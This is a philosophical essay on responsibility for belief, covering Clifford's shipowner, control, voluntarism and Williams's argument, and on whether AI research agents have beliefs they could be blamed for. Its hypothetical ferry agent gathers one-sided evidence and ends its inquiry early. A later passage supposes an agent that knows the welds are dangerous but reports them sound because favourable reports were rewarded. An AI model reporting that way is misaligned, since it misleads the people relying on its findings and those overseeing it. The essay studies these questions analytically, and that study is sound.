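# Responsibility for belief, and whether AI systems could be blameworthy for theirs

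## Why responsibility for belief is a puzzle

Doxastic responsibility is responsibility for what one believes. A person has it when others can rightly praise or blame her for believing something, rejecting it, or staying undecided. The topic belongs to both ethics and epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and is often called "the ethics of belief", after an 1877 essay by the mathematician William Kingdon Clifford. People often blame one another for beliefs. They might blame a juror for judging a defendant by his face, or an uncle for believing a rumour he could have checked in a minute. Yet hardly anyone seems able to believe something just by deciding to, and in other matters people tend to excuse what a person could not help. The question now also arises for AI systems, because some of them run their own inquiries and return conclusions that are sometimes false.

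The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) recounts the story Clifford began with. A shipowner is about to send passengers across the Atlantic when it occurs to him that his ship is rickety and that repairs would be slow and expensive. He pushes the worry aside and sincerely convinces himself that the ship is seaworthy. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held the owner guilty of the deaths because he had formed his belief "by stifling his doubts" when he should have investigated. Clifford thought the owner would be exactly as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. From this he drew his famous principle: "It is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone to believe anything on insufficient evidence." Peter van Inwagen later spelled out a companion principle that Clifford seems to have held, which forbids ignoring relevant evidence or dismissing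 it too easily.

Suppose a ferry company asks a research agent whether an ageing class of vessel is fit for another season. A research agent is an AI system, usually a language model with tools, that chooses its own searches, reads the results and decides when to conclude. The first page the agent opens is favourable, and nine of its next ten searches look for more favourable evidence. It gives one line to a report of cracked welds, stops with most of its search budget unused, and wrongly reports that the vessels are sound. Nobody told the agent to favour that answer, it has no insurance to collect, and perhaps it never had a doubt to stifle. But its inquiry, like the shipowner's, favoured one answer and ended too soon.

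### Three claims that cannot all be true

Osborne, in *A Social Solution to the Puzzle of Doxastic Responsibility*, borrows the name of the puzzle from Miriam McCormick and states it as a conflict between three claims:

- **Responsible:** we sometimes rightly hold people responsible for their doxastic attitudes, that is, for their beliefs and similar states.
- **Control:** responsibility for a thing requires voluntary control over it.
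- **Non-voluntary:** beliefs are not subject to the will, so we lack voluntary control over them.

Each claim is plausible on its own. Clifford's story supports Responsible. People rely on Control when they excuse a driver who has a first, unforeseeable seizure at the wheel. Anyone can test Non-voluntary by trying, for a large imaginary reward, to believe that the room they are sitting in is under water. But if Control and Non-voluntary are both true, nobody is ever responsible for a belief, including the shipowner, so Responsible is false.

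The claims can't all be true, and philosophers have tried rejecting each one. A few reject Responsible. Osborne counts Neil Levy among them and, with some hesitation, William Alston, whose work on control shaped the modern debate. On this view, the bereaved may still blame the owner for what he did (selling the tickets, never sending for a surveyor), but not for the belief itself.

Many more reject Control. Most of them, including Pamela Hieronymi and Angela Smith, argue that people have some non-voluntary control over their beliefs and that this is enough for responsibility. Osborne defends the less popular view that responsibility for belief needs no control of any kind. He concedes that this meets heavy resistance, since most philosophers think every form of responsibility requires some kind of control. He is partly motivated by impatience with the alternatives. The literature now contains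 evaluative, rational, guidance and reflective control, along with several others, and there are few agreed limits on what may count as control.

Carl Ginet, Sharon Ryan and Matthias Steup reject the remaining claim, Non-voluntary. They defend doxastic voluntarism, the view that at least some beliefs are under voluntary control.

However, the three claims conflict only if "voluntary control" means the same thing in Control as in Non-voluntary. If responsibility requires only some ability to affect one's beliefs over time, and people lack only the ability to believe on the spot, then the claims can all be true. Whether they conflict therefore depends on what kind of control is at issue, and over what.

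### Control, and what it is control over

A doxastic attitude is a stance on whether a proposition is true. The owner could believe that his ship is sound, disbelieve it, or suspend judgement. He could also have a degree of confidence in it, which philosophers call a credence and measure from 0 to 1. Osborne means his account to cover belief, disbelief and suspension, and he suspects that it extends to credences. This wider range matters because suspending judgement was probably the right response to the evidence in both cases. The owner was worried but had no inspection, and the agent had a one-sided sample. The range may also matter for control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), people may have more power to give up a belief, by doubting it, than to form one.

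To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some purpose, which a person can choose to do without believing it. A dinner guest might go along with the host's theory of the stock market out of politeness, and an engineer might assume a bolt is faulty because lives depend on it. Alston used this distinction between acceptance and belief to explain away many apparent cases of believing at will. According to *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), a handout for a Harvard course on epistemic normativity, he thought that observers often mistake an action, such as resolving to act as if something were true or adopting it as a working hypothesis, for a belief formed at will.

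A different shipowner might think his ship is a wreck and sign the sailing papers anyway. He would be accepting that she is sound without believing it. That is fraud, and blaming him for it raises no puzzle, because signing is an act. Clifford's owner is a harder case because he sincerely believes his ship is sound. It is not obvious which of the two the research agent resembles. Its statement that the vessels are sound might express something like a belief, or it might only be the output the task required. Blaming the agent for a *belief* requires the former.

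Alston's 1988 taxonomy is still the usual starting point for discussing control. He distinguished four kinds, each with an everyday example and a counterpart in belief.

| Kind of control | How it works | Everyday example | Example with belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | One simply does the thing, with no other act in between | Raising an arm | Coming to believe that the ship is sound merely by deciding to |
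| Non-basic immediate | One does it right away by doing something else, if the world cooperates | Opening a door | Opening a book and reading the first word on page 3, so as to have a belief about what it is |
| Long-range | One works towards a chosen result over time, in between other activities | Losing weight | Bringing oneself round to a chosen opinion by picking what to read and whom to spend time with |
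| Indirect influence | One's acts affect the result without aiming at it, or aim at it with poor odds | Getting fitter because the new office is a long walk away | Drifting in one's politics after many dinners with relatives who vote the other way |

Voluntarists and their opponents mainly argue about whether the belief example in the first row ever happens. William James conceded a lot to the opponents in *The Will to Believe*, even though the title makes him sound like a defender of belief at will. He asked whether anyone could, just by willing it, believe that Abraham Lincoln's existence is a myth, or that two one-dollar bills add up to a hundred dollars. He answered that we can say such things, but we are "absolutely impotent to believe them".

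The reader in the book example can choose to form a belief about the word, but what is printed on the page determines which belief she forms. Alston made much the same point about gathering evidence. He thought it gives people some control over whether they form an attitude on a question, but almost never over which attitude they form. Clifford's shipowner could have sent for a surveyor that same afternoon, but the state of the hull would then have determined his opinion, whatever he was hoping for.

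A self-deceiver would want long-range control because it involves aiming at a particular belief. It differs from indirect influence partly in that aim and partly in its success. Alston's classic case of mere influence is a man who finds Pascal's wager convincing but cannot simply decide to believe in God, so he goes to mass and takes holy water in the hope that belief will follow. He aims at a particular belief, but his chances are too poor to call it control. Clifford's account leaves unclear which kind the shipowner exercised. If he set out to convince himself, he exercised long-range control, and it worked. If he merely turned his mind away whenever an unpleasant thought came up, he influenced his belief without aiming at a particular one.

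Philosophers now usually use *direct* control to mean the basic kind, and many call any control that works through a further act *indirect*. Nearly everyone grants that people have some indirect control over their beliefs, but most contemporary authors deny that they have direct control. Alston argued against epistemic duties on the ground that people have too little voluntary control of any kind over their beliefs. The research agent's choice of searches, the weight it gives to what it reads and its decision to stop correspond to the acts through which people control their beliefs indirectly, though it is a further question whether they amount to control in a machine.

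### Three senses of "responsible"

The meaning of "responsible", like that of "control", is disputed. In 1996, Gary Watson distinguished two kinds of responsibility, attributability and accountability. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), Shoemaker argued that answerability is a third, distinct kind. The shipowner may be responsible in all three senses, on different grounds.

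An attitude is attributable to a person when it expresses what she is like or cares about. The owner's belief came from caring more about his repair bills than his passengers, and from a readiness to think whatever was comfortable. Someone who calls him callous for it can be judging his character without claiming that he owes her anything. Watson's example is a friend who gives up her ideals for a dull, secure job. One may find the choice cowardly and still agree that it is nobody else's business.

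The shipowner is answerable for his belief if others can rightly ask him for the reasons behind it. A passenger, for example, could ask why he thinks the ship is sound. Osborne adds two requirements: the reasons must be the ones on which the owner actually holds the belief, and they must bear on whether it is true. "Repairs would have made me miss the season" explains the belief but does not justify it. Not everything about a person is open to this sort of question. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker under the same main title, gives the example of height, where "Why are you so short?" can at most be a request for an explanation.

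Accountability involves other people's demands. The families of the drowned may insist that the owner ought to have inspected his ship before trusting it, resent him because he did not, and want him to make amends. In *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs*, Luvisotto (2023) follows Watson in tracing the control condition to fairness, since it seems unfair to make demands of people, and to sanction them afterwards, over things they could not have done differently. Attributability involves no such demands, so this reason for requiring control does not apply to it. The control condition is therefore most persuasive when applied to accountability, and philosophers may disagree over the triad partly because they have different senses of responsibility in mind.

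Luvisotto thinks that the literature has modelled responsibility for belief almost entirely on accountability and so has neglected attributability. If she is right, one could grant that the owner could not help his belief and still hold that it reflects badly on him. A sceptic will reply that this only grades him, as one might grade apples. Luvisotto answers that people take such judgements personally, unlike mere grades. Being wrongly thought lazy hurts in a way that being wrongly thought a Gemini does not. That seems true, but the fact that people take a judgement personally doesn't quite show that they are responsible for what it describes.

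Smith rejects the whole division. She holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that accountability is just answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others. Shoemaker's counterexamples are attitudes that reflect on a person even though it would be pointless to ask her to justify them, such as a mother's love for a son she knows to be a serial killer. Smith replies that even this love rests on reasons, including their shared history, but she admits that she sees no rational way to settle the disagreement. The disagreement matters less for belief, because beliefs are among the clearest examples of attitudes that rest on reasons. Osborne makes the more modest claim that accountability requires answerability, so people can hold someone to account for an attitude only if it makes sense to ask her to justify it.

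A research agent will give reasons for its conclusion when a user asks, but they may not be the ones it based that conclusion on. It is also unclear whether a one-sided search expresses anything about the agent itself, rather than about the people who trained it.

### Bad beliefs and blameworthy believers

As Smith makes explicit, a person can be responsible for a belief without being at fault for it. Being responsible for something means being open to criticism if it turns out to violate a norm. A careful shipowner is as responsible for his well-founded confidence as Clifford's shipowner is for his unfounded confidence. Doxastic responsibility is likewise different from believing responsibly, which is one of the things a person can get credit for.

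A person can also hold an unjustified belief without being blameworthy for it. Suppose a surveyor inspecting a ship's hull is taking a new medicine that makes him leap to conclusions, and the label doesn't warn of this. His opinion of the hull lacks proper support, but few people would blame him for it. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* criticises Alston's account of blame for conflating being unjustified with being blameworthy, because most theorists think a person can do something impermissible without being blameworthy.

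The reverse case is less obvious and more important for AI systems. Suppose an owner has ordered his clerks never to bring him complaints about his ships. He sees only favourable evidence, so his confidence fits the evidence he has, and many philosophers would therefore call it justified. He still looks blameworthy. The research agent may be in a similar position. Its conclusion could have been fair given the pages it had read, and the problem was how it had chosen them. The fact that its conclusion was false does not show much either way, since an even-handed search can also end in error if the sources are wrong. Similarly, the belief in Clifford's second ending is true but no better founded for it.

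A belief can be faulty by epistemic standards, which concern evidence and truth, by moral standards, or by prudential standards, which concern the believer's own good. These standards can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the ethics of belief describes a cancer patient who has read that people who firmly expect to survive are more likely to do so. Expecting to survive would be prudent for him, even if he knows that his evidence is insufficient, and it would hardly be immoral. The shipowner's belief served his own interests well enough, since the insurance paid out, but it failed by epistemic and moral standards.

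Clifford tended to treat an epistemic fault as if it were already a moral one. According to the same entry, an epistemic obligation to have sufficient evidence for our beliefs implies a *moral* obligation to have it only if we are also morally obliged to meet our epistemic obligations. Clifford defended that link by arguing that people depend on one another's word, and that carelessness over small matters lowers standards over large ones. The link hardly needs defending when a belief concerns the safety of a ship full of passengers, but it looks strained when the belief is an idle one about which hand Napoleon wrote with. It seems better to say that the person with the idle belief has made an intellectual mistake and wronged nobody. (Philosophers disagree about whether such a mistake can deserve its own kind of blame, distinct from moral blame.) Clifford's point about habits may carry over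 to AI systems rather well, since whatever disposed the agent to look for support about ferries will probably still influence it when the next user asks about a drug.

All this assumes that believing on insufficient evidence is a fault, and James denied that it always is. He held that when a choice between two beliefs is live, unavoidable and momentous, and the evidence cannot settle it, we may and must let our "passional nature" decide. His reason was that "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!" are separate commands, and Clifford had put the second above the first. This does not excuse the shipowner, because an inspection could have settled his question. But it does mean that when he or a research agent may stop looking depends partly on how one weighs a missed truth against a false belief.

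## Whether AI systems have beliefs to be responsible for

Clifford could assume that his shipowner believed something, but no one can assume this about the research agent that approved the ferries. If the agent's report expressed no belief, the ferry company might still have a complaint against whoever supplied the system, but there would be no belief to blame the agent for.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) need a notion of AI belief for their work on honesty, and they point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no theory of belief is generally accepted. Representationalists, dispositionalists and interpretationists disagree about what it takes to have a belief, and an AI system would qualify more easily on some of these views than on others.

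### What each theory asks of a language model

Representationalists hold that someone who believes that the vessels are sound has an internal state that represents the vessels as sound and functions as a belief, for instance by combining with other states in reasoning. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's judgement that most philosophers of mind probably hold some version of this view. A language model certainly has internal states. These include its weights, which are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it processes text, and its activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as it reads or writes each token (a word or part of one). It is less clear that any of these represent the condition of a ferry. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli 2026) lists four criteria that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed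 for counting an internal representation as belief-like. Roughly, the representation should track the truth (accuracy), fit with the model's other representations (coherence), work the same way across different subjects (uniformity), and affect what the model does (use).

Dispositionalists explain belief in terms of what the believer would do. A woman who thinks a ferry is unsafe will tend to stay ashore, warn her friends, and be surprised when it docks safely. Narrow versions of the theory include only dispositions of this kind, while wide versions add dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, which would exclude any system that has none. But *AI Wellbeing* observes that few theories of belief have required a belief to come with any experience. Not requiring it seems right, since people still believe that Paris is in France during dreamless sleep. For a language model, then, the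 main difficulty is that a belief should show up in many dispositions, and a tendency to call the ferry sound in reply to one question is only one.

Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. *AI Wellbeing* distinguishes a pure version of this view, on which predictive success is sufficient, from a supplemented version that adds background conditions. The usual reason for adding conditions is that one can predict a thermometer quite well by supposing that it believes the room is at 19 degrees and wants to display that temperature, but few people want to credit it with either attitude.

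*AI Wellbeing* concludes that, on every viable interpretationist or narrow dispositionalist theory, language agents (agents built around a language model) have beliefs and desires. This conclusion depends partly on which theories count as viable, since an opponent can always propose a further condition. But the interpretationist's question is partly empirical, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder 2026) presents a way to test it.

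The researchers gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will score higher. For each case they asked for three judgements of probability and thirteen decisions, such as whether to order a test or take a bet at given odds. They then assumed that all sixteen answers depended on a single number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that a higher number always made the corresponding decision more likely. If the model has nothing like a belief, its answers to some of the questions should be little help in predicting the rest.

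For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out outputs correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. Weak models did much worse. In the best models, asking for a probability alone recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the full set of answers. The weaker models also changed their behaviour when the same decision was presented differently, and often required a higher probability before acting if the action was described as a bet. That effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

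Smolin and Wilder cite two studies with less favorable results. In a 2025 study by Arka Pal and colleagues, models' stated confidence did not match their actions, and in a 2026 study by Chacha Chen and colleagues, models' probabilities broke the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder reply that people do both and still have beliefs. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect coherence, but it leaves open how much incoherence is too much for a system to have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's own tests also covered only one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions, which are very different from a week of research on ferries.

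### Beliefs and belief-like states

In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) define belief in a way that covers both people and machines. On their functionalist and dispositionalist definition, a state is a belief because of its actual and potential causal relations to sensory stimulation, behaviour and other mental states. They compare belief to a hard drive, which is defined by what it does for a computer, whether it stores files on metal platters or silicon chips. They don't claim to list every function that defines belief, but as a first attempt they suggest that believing a proposition involves being disposed to reason and act in ways that are rational on the assumption that it is true.

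The ferry company can use the definition to test whether its agent believes that the vessels are sound. If it does, it should leave hull repairs out when a user asks for a maintenance budget, and it should treat a second report of cracked welds as a conflict that needs explaining. If it repeats that the vessels are sound while budgeting for new hulls, it doesn't believe what it repeats. Agolli adds that a believer uses the proposition as an unconditional premise, whereas someone with a working hypothesis works out its consequences only to decide what to check next. This distinction is close to the one between belief and acceptance, and it means that what an agent does after reaching a conclusion is better evidence of belief than the conclusion itself.

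Ma and Valton's main example, COMPAS, is much simpler than a research agent. It is an algorithm that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend, and Ma and Valton count its scores as beliefs. That seems generous, because COMPAS produces a number and a judge does most of the reasoning and acting that follows. A research agent fits the definition better because it acts on its own intermediate conclusions to choose its next search.

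Ma and Valton suggest that anyone who thinks current systems lack beliefs, perhaps because they lack the right kind of agency, can speak of "belief-like states" instead. They expect this to make very little difference to their project, and they are probably right about part of it. Some philosophers think that a belief can wrong the person it is about even if nobody acts on it, which they call doxastic wronging. COMPAS gave Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, a risk score of 8, and gave Vernon Prater, a white man with two armed robberies and an attempted one, a score of 3. Ma or Valton, but not both, finds it intuitive that Borden's score wronged her even if nobody ever saw or used it. If COMPAS has only belief-like states, they suggest, then perhaps she suffered a "shmoxastic wrong" instead, though her complaint hardly depends on which word is correct.

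The change of word matters more for blame, because blame depends on what a belief-like state lacks. If it lacks only consciousness or a human sort of structure, but still rests on reasons and shifts when they do, it still makes sense to ask the agent to justify its view of the ferries, and at least answerability might survive. But Ma and Valton retreat from "belief" because AI systems may lack the agency that believers need, and they suspect that the capacity to bear responsibility also depends on agency. If agency is what is missing, the systems can't be blamed either. Ma and Valton accept that, for now, designers or deployers will generally be the ones to hold responsible for what such systems "believe", though they think this could change as the systems gain autonomy and more control over their own states.

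### Where an AI system's belief might be

Even someone who grants that the agent has beliefs has to say which part of the system holds them. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the model, a particular set of weights, from an instance, which is those weights together with the text of one conversation or task. Many agents also have a memory, which is a file or database that they can read and write and that remains after the task ends.

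In a variant of the ferry case, the agent's model learned from years of trade journals that admired this class of vessel, so in a fresh conversation with no documents, it nearly always answers that the vessels are sound. In this week's task, the agent reads the report of cracked welds, concludes that the vessels are unsafe, drafts a notice withdrawing them from service, and looks up the price of replacements. Its memory also has an entry from March that reads "Hull condition unresolved, awaiting survey". The weights favour belief that the vessels are sound, the agent's work this week expresses disbelief, and the memory entry records suspended judgement.

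On a functionalist view, the disbelief is the best candidate for what the agent thinks now, because it is guiding what the agent does. The entry from March has no effect until the agent reads it, so until then it is no more a belief than an unread diary is, although once loaded it can influence everything that follows. The disposition in the weights will return tomorrow, when another user opens a new conversation without the report. A surveyor who condemned the ferries on Tuesday and sincerely praised them on Wednesday would seem forgetful or two-faced. Neither word quite fits the agent, because Wednesday's conversation may have no access to Tuesday's.

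An agent also has different degrees of control over its weights, its conclusions during a task and its memory entries. A running agent cannot normally alter its weights, so only its developer can normally correct a prejudice stored there. The agent can affect what it concludes during a task by choosing what to read and how long to reason, much as people affect their own opinions. It can also overwrite a memory entry in one step, which is relevant to whether anyone can choose what to believe. Blaming the agent for "its belief" about the ferries is therefore ambiguous, and on one reading it means blaming the agent for something only its developer could have changed.

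Smolin and Wilder measured how much probability estimates vary between instances of one model. They had a model reason about a case several times, without asking it for a number, and then took repeated probability estimates from each line of reasoning. In the two models they tested this way, about half of the variation in the estimates for a given case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Answers from one line still helped to predict decisions in another, so the weights do contribute something stable. But two runs of the ferry agent could read the same pages and reach different degrees of confidence because they had reasoned about them differently.

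### What a model encodes and what it reports

All of this assumes that the agent's words are a fair guide to its state. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that a model's words often aren't. Their main tool was a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. They had a model answer many questions, marked each answer right or wrong, and recorded the activations at a chosen layer and token. They then trained the probe to predict the mark from the activations alone. It worked best at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

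They scored each method by how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Mistral-7b-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the probe scored 0.85, while the model's own judgments of whether its answers were true scored 0.74. On a test of gender bias in reading pronouns, the probe scored 0.92 and the model's judgments scored 0.40, which is worse than chance. They also drew 30 answers to each question and had the probe pick the best. This raised accuracy by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points on some types of question, mainly ones where the model on its own showed no preference for the correct answer. The researchers conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still consistently give a wrong one.

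The study doesn't establish that such a model *believes* the right answer and fails to say so, because a system can contain information without believing it, as a tree's rings contain its age. Agolli distinguishes between the information a system contains, the information it uses in keeping or dropping a conclusion, and the information it can draw on when assessing itself. A probe shows only that the model contains the information. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to intervene, for example by strengthening or weakening an internal signal and watching whether the model's behaviour changes. Agolli cites 2026 work by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues that gives this kind of causal evidence that internal representations of confidence drive models' decisions to decline to answer.

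The probes also transferred badly. Orgad and colleagues trained them on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but the probabilities that the model gave to its output words were enough to achieve nearly all of that success. Probes did much better than this only between tasks that called for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers infer that models have several skill-specific encodings of truth and no universal one. This is a difficulty for a representationalist who wants Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity, although people may not represent truth uniformly either. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so the scores may not hold for the much larger systems that now run research agents.

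More recent work suggests that models have limited insight into their own states. Agolli describes a 2025 experiment in which Jack Lindsey planted representations of known concepts in a model's activations and asked the model about its own states. The most capable models succeeded in only about 20 per cent of trials, even under the best conditions.

Friedl and colleagues give a more general reason for caution, which is that good marks in training cannot guarantee sincerity. They imagine an AI system that answers questions about the weather, only some of which its developers can check. Training rewards the answers that the developers mark as correct. One system might learn to report its own best guess, and another might learn to predict what the developers would accept. As long as the marking is accurate, both earn the same rewards, and their answers differ only on the questions that the developers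 can't check. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour can be certain of producing the honest system. Their theorem concerns idealised agents that are assumed to have beliefs, so it does not show that any current model misreports what it believes.

The gap affects what one could blame an agent for. Suppose the ferry agent had registered that the welds were dangerous, and was using that information elsewhere in its planning, but reported that the vessels were sound because it had been rewarded for favourable reports. Its fault would then lie in its report rather than its belief, much like the fraudulent shipowner's. The opposite case is Friedl and colleagues' football referee, who trusts an excellent linesman on the one occasion when the linesman is wrong. He honestly reports a belief that is false through no fault of his own.

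### Pattern completion and playing a character

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, hold that language models complete patterns and never form beliefs or judgements. They describe text generation as a walk on a graph, where each point is a token, each link has a probability learned from data, and the model moves between points by sampling. They argue that nothing in this process treats a true continuation differently from a false one. The model gives a true answer when the probabilities happen to match the facts or when something external constrains them, and what looks like a conclusion is only the point where the walk ended. More data and larger models make the probabilities more exact but do not change the kind of process.

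The argument applies directly to research agents, because Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that search tools, retrieved documents or external memory make a difference. They say these additions make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". They also contrast the model with a person, whose judgements draw on perception, memory of particular events and emotion, and whose errors meet resistance from the world and other people.

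A functionalist can accept the description of the walk and reject the conclusion. One could also describe a surveyor's speech as a sequence of muscle movements, each with some probability given the state of his nervous system, and he would still have an opinion about the hull. The probabilities in the graph depend on the whole preceding text, and the graph doesn't show how the model computes them. If the model computes them partly by working out whether the welds are safe, then the walk expresses its judgement in words.

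The claim that nothing inside a model distinguishes truth from falsehood also looks too strong, since Orgad and colleagues' probes could often distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones. But Orgad and colleagues also give the deniers some support by suggesting that mechanisms favouring likely text may override whatever favours true text, which would explain why a model that encodes the right answer gives the wrong one. Deniers can explain Smolin and Wilder's results by saying that people write fairly coherently and models have copied that coherence. But people also pick up many of their habits of thought from others, and we still treat the resulting opinions as their own.

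Another objection is that the only believer is a fictional character. On this view, the model plays a character, usually a helpful and well-informed assistant, and the character's beliefs are no more the model's than a stage doctor's diagnosis is the actor's. The same model can write as a confident shipowner or an alarmed surveyor on request, and it would be odd to attribute both opinions to it.

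The comparison with an actor has weaknesses, however. We can say that an actor playing a doctor doesn't believe the diagnosis because he has beliefs of his own, which he goes back to after the show. If the model likewise has a settled view behind its characters, then it has beliefs, and the objection shows only that people have looked for them in the characters rather than in the model. If it has no such view, it isn't much like an actor. Also, a stage doctor never operates on anyone, whereas an agent that "plays" a ferry inspector may send a real withdrawal notice and order real replacements. The more consistently a character's opinions guide such actions, the harder it is for a functionalist to see what they lack that real beliefs have.

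Smolin and Wilder list the model in a particular persona as a candidate for the believer, alongside the weights and the instance. Their method could in principle compare the beliefs that one model shows under several personas, but they compared lines of reasoning instead. If the persona were the believer, an operator could remove it by editing a few lines of instructions, which would make it a strange thing to blame.

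Experiments won't settle whether playing the functional role of a belief is enough for having one. Supplemented interpretationists can exclude language models by adding perception, or a stake in the outcome, to their background conditions, but they then need to explain why belief requires it, since it might matter only for consciousness or moral standing. Functionalists have a more practical problem, because Smolin and Wilder leave to future work whether attributing beliefs predicts behaviour equally well beyond single decisions. An agent's opinion of the ferries would have to stay reasonably steady through dozens of searches, a draft and a revision before we could say with much confidence that the agent held it.

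## Whether anyone can choose what to believe

An AI agent that keeps a memory file can overwrite an entry in one step, so it may seem able to choose what to believe, which people apparently can't do. Philosophers who deny that people can believe at will disagree about why. Some think that human psychology happens to rule it out, in which case a machine might still be able to do it. Others think that the concept of belief rules it out for any believer, human or machine.

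### Believing for a reward

Alston asked his readers whether they could start believing, right then and just by deciding to, that the United States is still a colony of Great Britain. To give them a motive, he told them to imagine being offered $500,000,000 and caring much more about the money than about the truth. He was sure that he could not do it, and he doubted that any human being could.

In *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, Bennett asks whether an inducement could get someone to believe a thing *immediately*, without giving her evidence for it and without her doing something else as a means to believing it. A fair test needs both conditions because they exclude cases that voluntarists don't have in mind. If a friend thinks Bennett incapable of threatening anyone, and he threatens to kick her shins unless she changes her mind, she may well change it, but only because he has just given her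 evidence. A bribe could also persuade her to see a hypnotist, who then gives her the belief.

Here, doing something "immediately" means doing it without using a means, regardless of speed. When a woman raises her arm for a reward, events in her nerves come between the offer and the movement, but she doesn't aim at those events as a way of getting her arm up. If she lifted her right arm with her left hand, she would be using a means. By this standard, a pill that produced any chosen belief within a second would not enable anyone to believe at will, because they would get the belief by doing something else at will, namely swallowing the pill.

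Sharon Ryan objects that failing Alston's test would not make belief involuntary. She imagines driving past a mother and child who are walking along the road. She could not run them over, even for a million dollars, yet she drives past them freely. But the driver is unwilling to run them over for the money, whereas Alston's reader is willing to form the belief, since he cares more about the money than the truth, and still can't form it.

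A bigger problem is that Alston's example is an absurd proposition, whereas voluntarists claim only that *some* beliefs are voluntary. Alston did consider less obvious propositions, and attributed apparent choices about them to acceptance or to a mistaken sense of having a choice. But he relied on introspection, which has led philosophers to opposite conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Robert Holcot, a fourteenth-century Dominican, who said that anyone honest will find he cannot make himself take a side by willing it, even when the question is open. Descartes also looked inward and found he could give or withhold assent to anything not completely certain.

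Even if Alston is right that his readers cannot believe something just because they are offered a reward for it, that is only a fact about human beings. Some other kind of believer might be able to do so.

### Williams's argument and the Credamites

Bernard Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe" (1973) that no believer could. It is a contingent fact that people can't blush at will, he said, but it is not a contingent fact that they can't believe at will. His main argument begins from the idea that beliefs aim at truth, so that to believe a ship is sound is to take it to be true that she is sound. It then goes roughly as follows:

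1. Someone who could acquire beliefs at will could acquire them whether or not they were true, and she would know that she could.
2. After doing so, she could not in full consciousness regard the result as a belief, something she takes to be true, while knowing that she had acquired it at will.
3. So she could never know, of any belief she held, that she had acquired it at will.
4. But nobody could know that she had an ability if she had to think, after each use of it, that she had not used it.
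5. So nobody has this ability.

Williams also suggested a bolder version of the argument, in which a person could not seriously think of the state she was about to choose as a belief, even before choosing it. Bennett rejects this version because a person can think clearly that she is about to give herself a false belief and will then be deluded, and she may want that.

Bennett invented a community called Credam to challenge step 4. Its members, the Credamites, occasionally think it would be good to believe something they don't believe, and will themselves to believe it. They can do this only if they already see some evidence for it. A Credamite wills himself to find that evidence stronger than the evidence against it, and after succeeding, he forgets that he willed it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sick Credamite who thinks she probably won't recover, but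 that believing she will would improve her chances. She chooses to believe it and forgets that she chose.

If a friend later tells her what she did, she may not believe the friend. If she does, she will usually lose the belief she willed and remember willing it. Credamites learn in this way that they have the ability, but while they still hold a willed belief, they never know that they willed it. Step 3 is true of them and step 5 is false.

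Bennett claims only that Williams gave no reason why Credam is impossible, and does not himself think it is really possible. He also points out that Williams's argument would rule out too much. If nobody can regard a state as her belief while knowing it came from something other than evidence, that applies to beliefs produced by hypnosis as much as to willed ones. Yet Williams thought people could coherently arrange to acquire beliefs through hypnosis or drugs, though he disapproved of doing so.

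The best reply on Williams's behalf concerns the Credamite's forgetting. In 1994, Dion Scott-Kakures argued that when people do something directly, an intention guides and monitors what they do, as a driver's intention to turn left guides her steering. He thought an intention to acquire a belief can't do this, because it belongs to an outlook that doesn't support the belief, and success would replace that outlook with another. The Credamite's forgetting looks like a break between two such outlooks, because he sets out to change his mind but is in no position to see that he has done what he set out to do.

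One of Bennett's own points strengthens this reply. He grants that some creature's brain might work so that wanting to believe something immediately caused the belief, but he denies that this would make its beliefs voluntary. A person can wish that her arm would go up just because she wants it to, without her raising it. That wish makes sense, so raising an arm must involve more than its going up because one wants it to. Likewise, the Credamites' beliefs may change when they want them to without the Credamites changing them, and the story does not rule this out.

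Dana Radcliffe replied to Scott-Kakures that the intended belief need not clash with the person's present outlook. Someone who has never heard the arguments for or against God's existence might want to believe in God and see nothing unjustified in doing so. The beliefs that Credamites will themselves to hold don't clash with their outlook either, since they are limited to what the Credamites could sanely have believed anyway. This weakens Scott-Kakures's premise, but it doesn't explain how a person could keep track of what she was doing while she did it. The Credamites therefore seem to defeat Williams's argument as he stated it, without showing that anyone could believe at will.

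Part of the argument survives in Barbara Winters's principle that nobody can believe both that she has a certain belief and that it arose and persists in a way unconnected with its truth. The principle fits both the Credamite who loses her belief on learning where it came from and the one who keeps it because she has found good evidence in the meantime. It allows for believing at will, but not for knowingly holding a belief that has never had any support except the will.

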